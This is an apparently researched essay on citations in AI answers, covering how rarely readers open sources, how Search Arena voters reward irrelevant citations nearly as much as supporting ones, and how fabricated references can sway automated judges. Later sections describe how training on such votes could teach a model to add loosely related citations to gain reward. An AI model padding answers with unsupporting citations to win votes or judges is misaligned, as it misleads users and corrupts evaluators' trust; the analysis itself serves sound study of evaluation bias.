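Suppose citations raise average confidence in right answers from 70% to 80%, and in wrong answers from 60% to 75%. People now trust right answers more, but they have become worse at telling them from wrong ones, because confidence rose by 10 percentage points for right answers and 15 for wrong ones. The difference, 10 − 15 = −5 points, would be positive if citations had helped. Experiments need to measure both confidence and decisions, because in Kim and colleagues' experiment links led people to reject more wrong answers but also made them more confident after seeing a wrong answer.

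To measure calibration as well, researchers would have to ask participants for the percentage chance that each answer is right, instead of a rating from 1 to 10. They could then count how many of the answers that participants gave an 80% chance were right. If only 60% were, participants were overconfident. Paying participants more for more accurate estimates would give them a reason to answer carefully.

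The researchers would also need to vary the citations separately from the answers. They could show both right and wrong answers with no citations, with citations to pages that support them, and with citations to pages that don't. Wrong answers with supporting pages would show how people's trust changes when the source itself is mistaken or one-sided.

A change in trust may not change what people do with an answer, as Martin-Boyle and colleagues found with PaperTrail. An experiment should therefore also record whether people use, correct or share the answer.

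## How often readers open the sources

A bare link can help a reader catch an error only if the reader opens it. Most people say they check AI answers at least occasionally, but records of what they click suggest that they rarely open the links.

### What people say they do

Alongside their experiment on source icons, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults in May 2025 who used an AI chatbot at least once a month. Of these, 39 said they never verified its answers, 14 said they always did, and the other 947 (94.7%) fell somewhere in between. The survey asked how often people used each of seven ways of checking, so this middle group probably includes both people who rarely use one of them and people who often use several.

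The most common methods were looking for more information online, reviewing the sources the AI provided, and finding out what other people had written about the topic. People were least likely to compare several chatbots or ask a chatbot how confident it was.

Of those asked why they checked, 58.5% said they wanted accurate information for themselves, and 52.2% wanted to be sure before sharing it. Another 39.8% said they were testing the AI, and 38.9% said they checked because the subject was important or high-stakes.

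On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents' average agreement was 2.92 that fact-checking takes too much time and 2.70 that they were unsure how to do it. They agreed slightly more that they often double-check answers (3.41), but also leaned towards saying that they check only if something seems obviously false (3.12). People who check only obvious errors will miss plausible ones, which are where a source would be most useful. In separate interviews with eight young AI users, one said that in a rush she probably wouldn't check a source because it meant "extra work".

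### What click records show

For Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, 900 US adults let researchers record the web addresses they visited in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, 12,593 of which produced an AI summary. People clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of visits to results pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary.

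The 1% is an estimate. Pew's researchers ran the searches again in April, collected up to three links from each summary, and counted a click if the next page the person had visited matched one of them. They would have missed clicks on further links, or on links that had changed since March. But they also counted clicks on ordinary results if the summary linked to the same page.

People might click less on some kinds of search whether or not a summary appears. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) therefore analysed the same data with a model that accounted for each search's wording and each person's habits. For a short search that wasn't a question, the odds of clicking an ordinary result were still about half as high when there was a summary. This doesn't prove that the summaries caused the difference.

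Pew's low rate per page is compatible with the survey's high rate per person. About 522 of Pew's participants saw at least one summary, averaging roughly 24 searches with summaries each over the month. If someone has a 1% chance of clicking a source in each of those searches, their chance of clicking at least once is 1 − 0.99^24, or about 21%, over a month and about 94% over a year. That person could truthfully say they sometimes check the sources, even though they click one in only 1% of searches with summaries.

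Readers of a newspaper's website opened cited articles much more often. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment that The Washington Post ran in October and November 2024. The site showed 10,922 readers an AI answer, with up to five cited articles, above its usual search results. After 14.3% of searches, the reader's next action was to open a cited article. At least 23% of the readers opened one at some point.

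The records show which article a reader opened but not which link they used, so some readers may have found the article in the ordinary results. People who search a newspaper's archive are also probably looking for something to read. Lee and colleagues note that a reader may click to verify an answer, but also to get more detail or fill a gap.

For chatbots, the available figures allow only a rough estimate. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) uses browsing records to study visits from ChatGPT to other websites. In July 2025, 6,056 people in the sample sent ChatGPT 184,030 messages. Over all ten months of data, the researchers counted 5,318 visits from ChatGPT to pages whose addresses they could classify. Even if all those visits had come from July's messages, that would be fewer than three visits per 100 messages. But the count excludes visits they couldn't classify, and many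 messages, such as requests to edit a letter, give users no reason to open a source.

Even people asked to judge an answer's accuracy may not check many of its sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine AI systems. ChatGPT's references had the highest hover and click rates, at about 22% and 12%. The paper doesn't specify whether these are percentages of references or of answers, and ChatGPT averaged 9.5 references per answer. A 12% click rate could therefore mean that students opened about one reference per answer, or that they opened none in seven out of eight answers. In Ding and colleagues' larger experiment, people hovered over a citation in about a tenth of the answers that had citations.

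### Wikipedia before chatbots

Even before AI systems supplied references, readers rarely opened them. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, Redi and colleagues, 2020) recorded how readers of the English Wikipedia used references over four weeks in March and April 2019. Readers clicked a reference in 0.29% of page views (0.56% on desktop and 0.13% on mobile). They hovered over a footnote to see the reference more often, in 1.4% of page views.

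Even these clicks weren't necessarily attempts to verify something. Piccardi and colleagues think people mostly open references when the article doesn't contain what they want to know. Short articles had an average click rate of 0.68%, compared with 0.27% for similar long ones. Readers also clicked references less often in the longer of two versions of the same article. References about births, deaths and marriages were especially popular.

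| Where | What people did | How often | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI users | Said they verify answers at least some of the time | 96.1% | People |
| Washington Post search | Opened a cited article at least once | At least 23% | People |
| Washington Post search | Opened a cited article as their next action | 14.3% | Searches |
| Google's AI summaries | Clicked a cited source | 1% | Visits to results pages with a summary |
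| Wikipedia | Clicked a reference | 0.29% | Page views |

The per-person rates are higher because each person has many chances to click. The last two rows are more comparable, but a Wikipedia article may have dozens of references, and a reader may want only one fact from it. The comparison therefore can't show that people check AI summaries more carefully than encyclopedia articles.

Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* that people may leave without clicking because the answer gave them what they needed, which researchers call "good abandonment". This is a sensible way to think about satisfaction, but readers who believe a wrong answer may leave just as satisfied.

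### What academic researchers check and skip

Academic researchers have more reason to check than most people, since an error could end up in their published work. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 11 PhD students and five postdoctoral researchers use AI tools for half an hour on tasks they had already planned. The participants explained their thinking aloud and didn't know beforehand that the study was about verification.

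How much participants checked depended partly on the task. People looking for literature followed links or searched for the papers elsewhere to see whether they were relevant and credible. Two of the three people who wanted ideas for a research proposal didn't check the sources, and one of those two said, "It's the idea that counts". People who asked for summaries of papers they knew checked them when something conflicted with what they remembered, but people often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers. Readers may therefore be least likely to check when they know too little to spot a mistake, although some participants said that unfamiliar subjects called for more care.

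Six participants put off checking until they needed to use the information in their research. This saves effort, because much of what an AI tool produces never ends up in the research. But they risk building on a false claim in the meantime, or forgetting that they never checked it. Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the later moment "may never come".

Six participants also noticed inaccuracies but did not investigate them. One saw that a summary gave the wrong version of GPT-4 but decided that it made no difference. The same person did investigate what "prior research" referred to in the summary, because the task depended on knowing where the paper's data came from.

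A successful check could also discourage further checks. One participant looked up a quotation and found its two halves in separate sentences of the paper. The participant was satisfied that it was correct and didn't check the other three.

Some attempts to check failed because links led to missing or incorrect pages, or because the AI had paraphrased a paper and searching it for the AI's wording didn't work. One participant rejected a paper because the tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review, and opening the link didn't correct the mistake.

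Nine of the 16 participants said they didn't trust these tools, so distrust alone doesn't make people check everything. They seemed to weigh the effort against how much the information mattered. The study is small, and people may have been more careful than usual because they had to explain themselves to an observer. The study could also have missed quick decisions not to check, since people don't always say these aloud.

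### Whether a few checkers are enough

Most readers might not need to check the sources if a few others do. Hardly anyone weighs a bag of flour after buying it, but the miller has a reason to fill it properly because somebody might. Citations could similarly encourage accuracy by making errors easier to expose.

On Wikipedia, the few readers who check references may help the rest, because anyone who finds a bad reference can correct the article for later readers. *Navigating Knowledge* (2025) reports more than 14 million reference clicks in a single month, despite the low rate per page view. The 0.29% click rate from Piccardi and colleagues also excludes editors, who may be the people who check most. But readers never clicked 93% of the 24 million cited addresses during the month, so a bad reference could easily go unnoticed for a long time.

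The number of people who see the same error makes a great difference. If *n* people see it and act independently, then

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − *c* × *d* × *r*)^*n*

where *c* is the share who open the source, *d* is the share of those who notice the error, and *r* is the share of those who report it. Suppose *c* is 1%, as in Pew's data. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 37% of people who opened a link gave the right answer when the AI was wrong, so that can stand in for *d*. An invented figure of 10% will do for *r*.

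| People who see the error | Chance that at least one reports it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | 31% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

A popular article or report may reach thousands of people, any of whom might catch a mistake. A chatbot often writes a new answer for each person, so if that person misses a mistake, there may be nobody else to catch it.

Reports could still improve the system, because errors in different answers often have a common cause, such as a search engine that favours poor sources. With the same figures, a million wrong answers would produce about 370 reports. That might be enough for a developer to find the cause and protect future users, but it wouldn't help most of the people who had already believed a wrong answer.

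For this to work, people have to report errors to someone who can fix them. The academic researchers in Visani Scozzi and colleagues' study usually rephrased their question, searched elsewhere or tried another AI tool. The strategies described in the study don't include reporting the problem to the developer. A developer might guess from a rephrased question that something had gone wrong, but not necessarily that a citation was at fault.

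The developer or publisher also has to lose something when errors come to light. A firm that publishes a report under its own name risks its reputation, although KPMG's faulty references were public for more than seven months before it withdrew its report. A chatbot developer may lose very little from one bad answer that one person saw. Warren and colleagues surveyed people who still used chatbots regularly, and 81% of them had received false or inaccurate answers in the previous 30 days. Because the survey excluded anyone who had given up on chatbots over such errors, it can't be used to estimate how many customers developers lose that way.

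Published audits come closer to meeting both conditions, because they count errors across thousands of answers and name the companies responsible. They can also look for errors that users miss. In the 2026 audits, working links to pages that don't support the claim were far more common than dead links. But if users complain mainly about dead links, developers have more reason to fix those.

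## Citations in preference votes and automated judging

Users also influence developers by voting on comparison websites such as Chatbot Arena, where people ask a question and pick the better of two answers from unnamed models. Developers can train models on these votes, which also determine public rankings. If voters reward citations even when the citations don't support the text, developers have a reason to add citations but little reason to make them accurate.

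### How to measure what a citation is worth

Win rates alone can't show whether citations attract votes. If the models that cite most are also the most capable, answers with many citations will win more often even if voters ignore the citations. Researchers therefore use the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates the strength of each AI model from its wins and losses, and add a term for the feature they want to study:

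P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* + *γ* × *z*))

Here *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two models, *z* is how much more of the feature there is in A's answer than in B's, and *γ* is a coefficient estimated from the votes. Because *a* and *b* already account for how good each model is on average, *γ* mainly reflects whether a model wins more often than usual when its answer has more citations than usual.

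The value of *z* is not simply the number of extra citations. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which used this method to adjust Chatbot Arena's rankings for length and formatting, defines it as

*z* = normalize((A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count))

The fraction is 0.33 for 10 citations against 5 and for 2 against 1, but 0.09 for 6 against 5. LMSYS doesn't define "normalize", which usually means rescaling so that one unit is one standard deviation.

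### The votes in Search Arena

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley (2025), applied this method to answers with citations in *Search Arena*, which they ran as a separate tab on Chatbot Arena. Between March 18 and May 8, 2025, they collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on search-augmented models, mostly from Perplexity, Google and OpenAI. Only 19.3% of the requests were for a simple fact. Others asked for analysis, recommendations or help with writing. People could open the citations but didn't have to before voting.

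The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, so a one-unit lead raises an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to about 55% (1 / (1 + e^−0.209) = 0.552).

One unit is probably several citations, because Miroyan and colleagues followed LMSYS in using normalized differences. They don't report the scale, but if the normalized difference had a standard deviation of 0.3 (an invented figure), one unit would be a lead of 13 citations to 7. A lead of 8 to 7 would then raise the chance of winning only to about 51%.

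A small advantage in each vote can affect a ranking. On Search Arena's rating scale, a coefficient of 0.209 is equivalent to about 36 points, and only 178 points separated the first of the 12 ranked models from the last.

The votes record personal preference, not accuracy. Leaving out ties, three experts who judged 100 of the contests agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The votes also had little to do with how well models answered short factual questions. OpenAI's smallest search model answered 91.2% of a sample from SimpleQA correctly but won 29.3% of its contests, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6% correctly and won 66.7%. Every model scored about 90% on that test, so the scores could hardly have explained the differences in votes.

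### Supporting and irrelevant citations

To find out whether it mattered to voters that cited pages supported the claims, Miroyan and colleagues took about 800 conversations, roughly 100 from each of eight kinds of request, and collected cited pages for 780. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims with their citations and labelled each cited page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. The researchers then added the number of citations with each label to the Bradley-Terry model.

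| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning an even contest with a one-unit lead |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 57% |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | 57% |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | |

Irrelevant citations were correlated with winning preference votes almost as strongly as supporting citations were. In a later conference summary, Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users "are not sensitive to relevance and quality of the cited sources".

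That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, partly because the sample is small. If one unit is one standard deviation and all 780 conversations had a vote, the margin of error would be about 0.14 for each coefficient and about 0.20 for the difference between the two. Voters could have a real preference for supporting citations that this sample is too small to detect. The result for contradicting citations is also hard to interpret, because a rare kind of citation could have a large effect that isn't statistically significant.

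The labels are uncertain too. The researchers told Gemini to choose "irrelevant" if the claim was completely irrelevant to the page, so a page on the right subject that doesn't establish the claim fits none of the three labels. Among the citations labelled irrelevant, the researchers found loosely related sources, invented connections, and claims that departed slightly from the page. Many of these would look fine to anyone who didn't read the page closely. People checked some of the labels, but the paper gives no figure for how often they agreed with Gemini.

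Miroyan and colleagues also don't report how often voters opened the sources. If voters rarely did, as click records from other sites suggest, supporting and irrelevant citations would have looked the same to them. Their votes would then show that they didn't check the citations, but they might have cared if they had known some were irrelevant.

### Length, thoroughness and topic

Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is "purely correlational rather than causal". Voters liked longer answers, for example, and longer answers have more room for citations. In April 2025, Arena, the organization behind the site, published an analysis of the first 7,000 usable votes. The coefficient for citations was 0.234, and it remained significant when the model also included length and the types of source cited, so length doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. But it is unclear whether the figures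 for supporting and irrelevant citations control for length. If they don't, both could be high partly because long answers contain more citations of each kind.

Thoroughness is harder to rule out as an explanation, because an answer that covers more ground usually draws on more sources, and voters may be rewarding the extra information. Perplexity's Sonar Pro cited more sources and won more often when it retrieved a large amount of text (63.9% of its contests) than when it retrieved a medium amount (57.6%). The same change made no significant difference to GPT-4o. Models that reasoned before answering generally did well even though they cited fewer sources than similar models that didn't reason first, so a high citation count is not necessary for winning.

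The topic of a question can change how much citations matter, though it can't favour one answer by itself because both answers respond to the same question. The effect of citations was largest for requests for analysis and not significant for requests for guidance, such as help fixing a program. People can often test that kind of advice by following it.

The type of source had a smaller effect than the number of citations. Voters tended to favour answers that cited technology sites (0.073), blogs and forums (0.061) and social media (0.057), and to disfavour those that cited Wikipedia (−0.071). The 2026 audit by Seo and colleagues counted many blogs and social media pages as unsuitable sources, so developers who follow the votes could make their systems cite worse sources. But a programming forum can be the best source for a programming question, and Wikipedia is often a poor one for recent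 events. In one comparison of answers about sports news, the losing answer cited Wikipedia and the winner cited a news outlet with more recent information.

An experiment could separate the effect of citations from the effects of other features that accompany them. Search Arena already varied citation format at random, showing some citations in the company's own style and others in a standard one. In the April analysis, the standard style had a small positive effect (0.044), but the full study found no significant effect. The site could also randomly hide the citations in some answers or replace them with irrelevant ones.

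Miroyan and colleagues hid citations in one test to avoid biasing the votes. They entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary chat section of the site, both with and without web search. The version with search won 143 contests and lost 156, with 245 ties, so there was no clear difference overall. Voters did prefer it for factual questions, and citations can't have been the reason.

In a separate test in Search Arena, the version without search won 90 contests against models with search and lost 126, a significant difference. The visible citations may not be the reason for the change, because the opponents and the questions were also different. People in the search section asked more often about current events, and such questions are hard to answer without search.

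### When it makes sense to prefer a cited answer

Preferring an answer with citations can be reasonable. LMArena (now Arena) viewed the early votes favourably: "Citations help people evaluate and believe in what they're reading." Someone who asks which laptop to buy may reasonably want links to reviews, even if they open them only after voting. Links also helped people reject more wrong answers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. A citation that supports its claim makes the answer more useful, and a voter should count it in the answer's favour.

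Voters who don't open the cited sources still have some reason to prefer answers with citations, if most citations are good. In the audit by Seo and colleagues, about 70% of citations passed the support test. A voter who can't tell which ones are good might give every citation the same partial credit, which would produce nearly equal coefficients for supporting and irrelevant citations.

This is a reason not to blame the voters, but their votes are still a problem for anyone who trains a model on them. Suppose finding a page that supports a claim takes five searches and finding a loosely related page takes one. If voters reward both citations equally, the developer gains no votes from the four extra searches.

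### Whether the leaderboard adjusts for citations

Arena could subtract the estimated effect of citations from each model's score, as LMSYS did for length and formatting in 2024. After that adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell from joint sixth place to eleventh, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from joint sixth to fourth. Length accounted for most of the effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for lists, headings and bold text.

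Search Arena made a similar adjustment for citations. In the April analysis, adjusting for the number of citations left several models tied in rank. In the full study, adjusting for length, citation count and source type together also brought the models' scores closer.

The default public ranking doesn't appear to include such an adjustment. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search ranking switched to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model on August 26, 2025, because style affected search answers differently from ordinary chat. Arena said it would study those effects. In May 2026, it added two corrections to the search ranking for a new way of collecting votes, neither of which concerns citations. One is for a bias towards the answer on the left, and the other is for an advantage to models from the same company as the model that answered earlier in the conversation. Releasebot's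 *Arena AI Release Notes*, which copies Arena's announcements, lists no change to the scoring of search answers between November 4 and December 3, 2026.

Arena also publishes a version of the search ranking with "style control", but its description of the data doesn't specify which features that version adjusts for.

Adjusting for the number of citations would remove deserved credit from answers that win because their sources are useful. Subtracting only the effect of irrelevant citations would be fairer, but someone would first have to compare the claims with the cited pages. Miroyan and colleagues limited that comparison to about 800 conversations because many pages were hard to download and the automated labelling was expensive.

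### Automated judges and authority bias

An automated judge that receives an answer's citations but not the cited pages is in much the same position as a voter who doesn't open the links. Researchers call a judge's tendency to rely too heavily on signs of authority "authority bias". *BiasScope* (2026) includes cited literature and phrases such as "studies show" among those signs, and describes a biased judge as one that neglects the answer's logic, accuracy or relevance.

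Early tests added fake references to answers. The best-known example is Chen and colleagues' *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), which showed, according to *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), that automated judges treat references as evidence of quality even if they are irrelevant or useless. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) used a similar method, having a model invent a book on the subject of the question, with a random author, a year between 1990 and 2024 and a page number. The reference looked plausible but gave the judge no real information.

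Added references don't raise every automated judge's scores. *Style Outweighs Substance* tested two ways of adding references to answers judged by GPT-4o mini. The first added real references from reputable sources to the end of each answer. The second tailored the references more closely to the answer and spread them through the text in an academic format. Neither method raised the scores as intended. The judge often labeled the references "unnecessary" and listed that as a reason for a lower score. The test covered only one model with one set of instructions, but it shows that authority bias isn't inevitable in automated judging.

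More recent tests have found related biases. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges preferred answers labelled as the work of an expert, followed by those labelled as human, AI and unknown. Judges saw the same two answers twice, with the labels swapped the second time. If a judge picked the first answer 60% of the time when it was labelled "human" and the second was labelled "LLM", but 50% of the time when the labels were reversed, the labels would have shifted the verdict by 10 percentage points, because nothing else changed.

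The judges also preferred answers labelled as recent, but rarely mentioned the date when explaining their verdicts. Although these labels are not citations, the result suggests that a judge's explanation may not show whether citations influenced its verdict.

In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) gave seven models 220,564 prompts that combined true and false claims with real and fabricated citations, in general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Both kinds of citation made the models hallucinate more often than no citation did. Fabricated citations attached to true claims caused the largest increases, of 3 to 22 percentage points. Hallucination rates for that combination reached 35% to 77% in general knowledge. The effect was smaller for legal claims, and the prestige of the journal or other venue made almost no difference.

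This is evidence that citations can disrupt how a model handles a claim, but the models were not choosing between two answers. Because the effect was larger on true claims, the problem can't just be that models accept false claims that come with a reference. A model might instead elaborate on the fabricated source, or treat a true claim as doubtful because the source looks wrong. To test judging, researchers could add a fabricated reference to one of two answers and count how often the judge changed its choice.

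### Ways to make judges more reliable

One safeguard is to give the judge specific factual criteria instead of asking for an overall opinion of the answer. Onweller and colleagues did this because earlier research had found that judges favoured long answers, answers in a certain position and answers from their own model. They don't report how much it reduced those biases. Seo and colleagues gave their judge the text of the cited page, and its judgments agreed strongly with people's. That doesn't measure authority bias either, but a judge that has the page has less need to rely on how the citation looks.

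Using several judges can also help. In November 2026, Arena began using judges from different AI companies to look for misbehaviour by agents, and now counts a case only if most of them agree. The benefit depends on whether the judges make different mistakes. If a fake reference fools each of three judges 20% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 10% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 20% of the time if all three are always fooled together. Models trained on similar text may well all favour answers with references.

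A developer could remove the citations before asking a judge which answer is better, much as OpenAI did when people compared WebGPT's answers with Reddit's. A second judge with access to the cited pages could then grade the citations. Irrelevant citations would then not raise the first score, and citations that support the answer would still get credit.

### What happens if votes or judges train models

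Training on votes can make a small tendency in them much stronger. Suppose a developer has a model write 64 answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose also, with invented figures, that the quality of the answers makes the reward vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that each standard deviation of extra citations adds 0.2. If both vary independently and follow a normal distribution, the chosen answer will on average have

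2.34 × 0.2 / √(0.5² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.87

standard deviations more citations than a typical answer. (The best of 64 random draws is on average about 2.34 standard deviations above the mean.) That is more citations than in about 81% of the candidates. Yet in a single vote between otherwise equal answers, a lead of one standard deviation would change the chance of winning only from 50% to 55%.

If irrelevant citations raise the reward as much as supporting ones, selecting answers by reward will increase both. Reinforcement learning could have a larger effect, because the model could learn to add loosely related citations to every answer.

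Developers can train on such votes. Miroyan and colleagues published their data and suggest using it to train reward models, possibly combined with objective measures such as whether citations support the claims. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena shares conversations from tests of unreleased models with the companies that make them, to help them improve the models.

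There is also evidence that developers can tune models to do well on the site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some companies had much more access to Arena's data than others and could use it to raise a model's ranking more than its general performance. That study covered chat models and did not examine citations. Search Arena didn't test unreleased models or give companies early access to its data while Miroyan and colleagues were collecting votes, so their results predate any training on those votes.

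None of this shows that voting has made AI systems cite more, or cite worse. Wen and colleagues trained a small model on Chatbot Arena votes, and people then accepted more of its wrong answers, but the experiment involved no web citations and has serious flaws. Changes in products are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's models cited the fewest sources in Arena's April 2025 analysis, about 2 to 2.5 per answer, and the most in the 2026 audit by Onweller and colleagues. But the 2025 models were answering ordinary questions, while the 2026 models were writing research reports, which need more sources. To find out whether votes were responsible, a developer would have to train two copies of a model, one with the votes and one without, give both the same questions and search results, and count their supporting and irrelevant citations.
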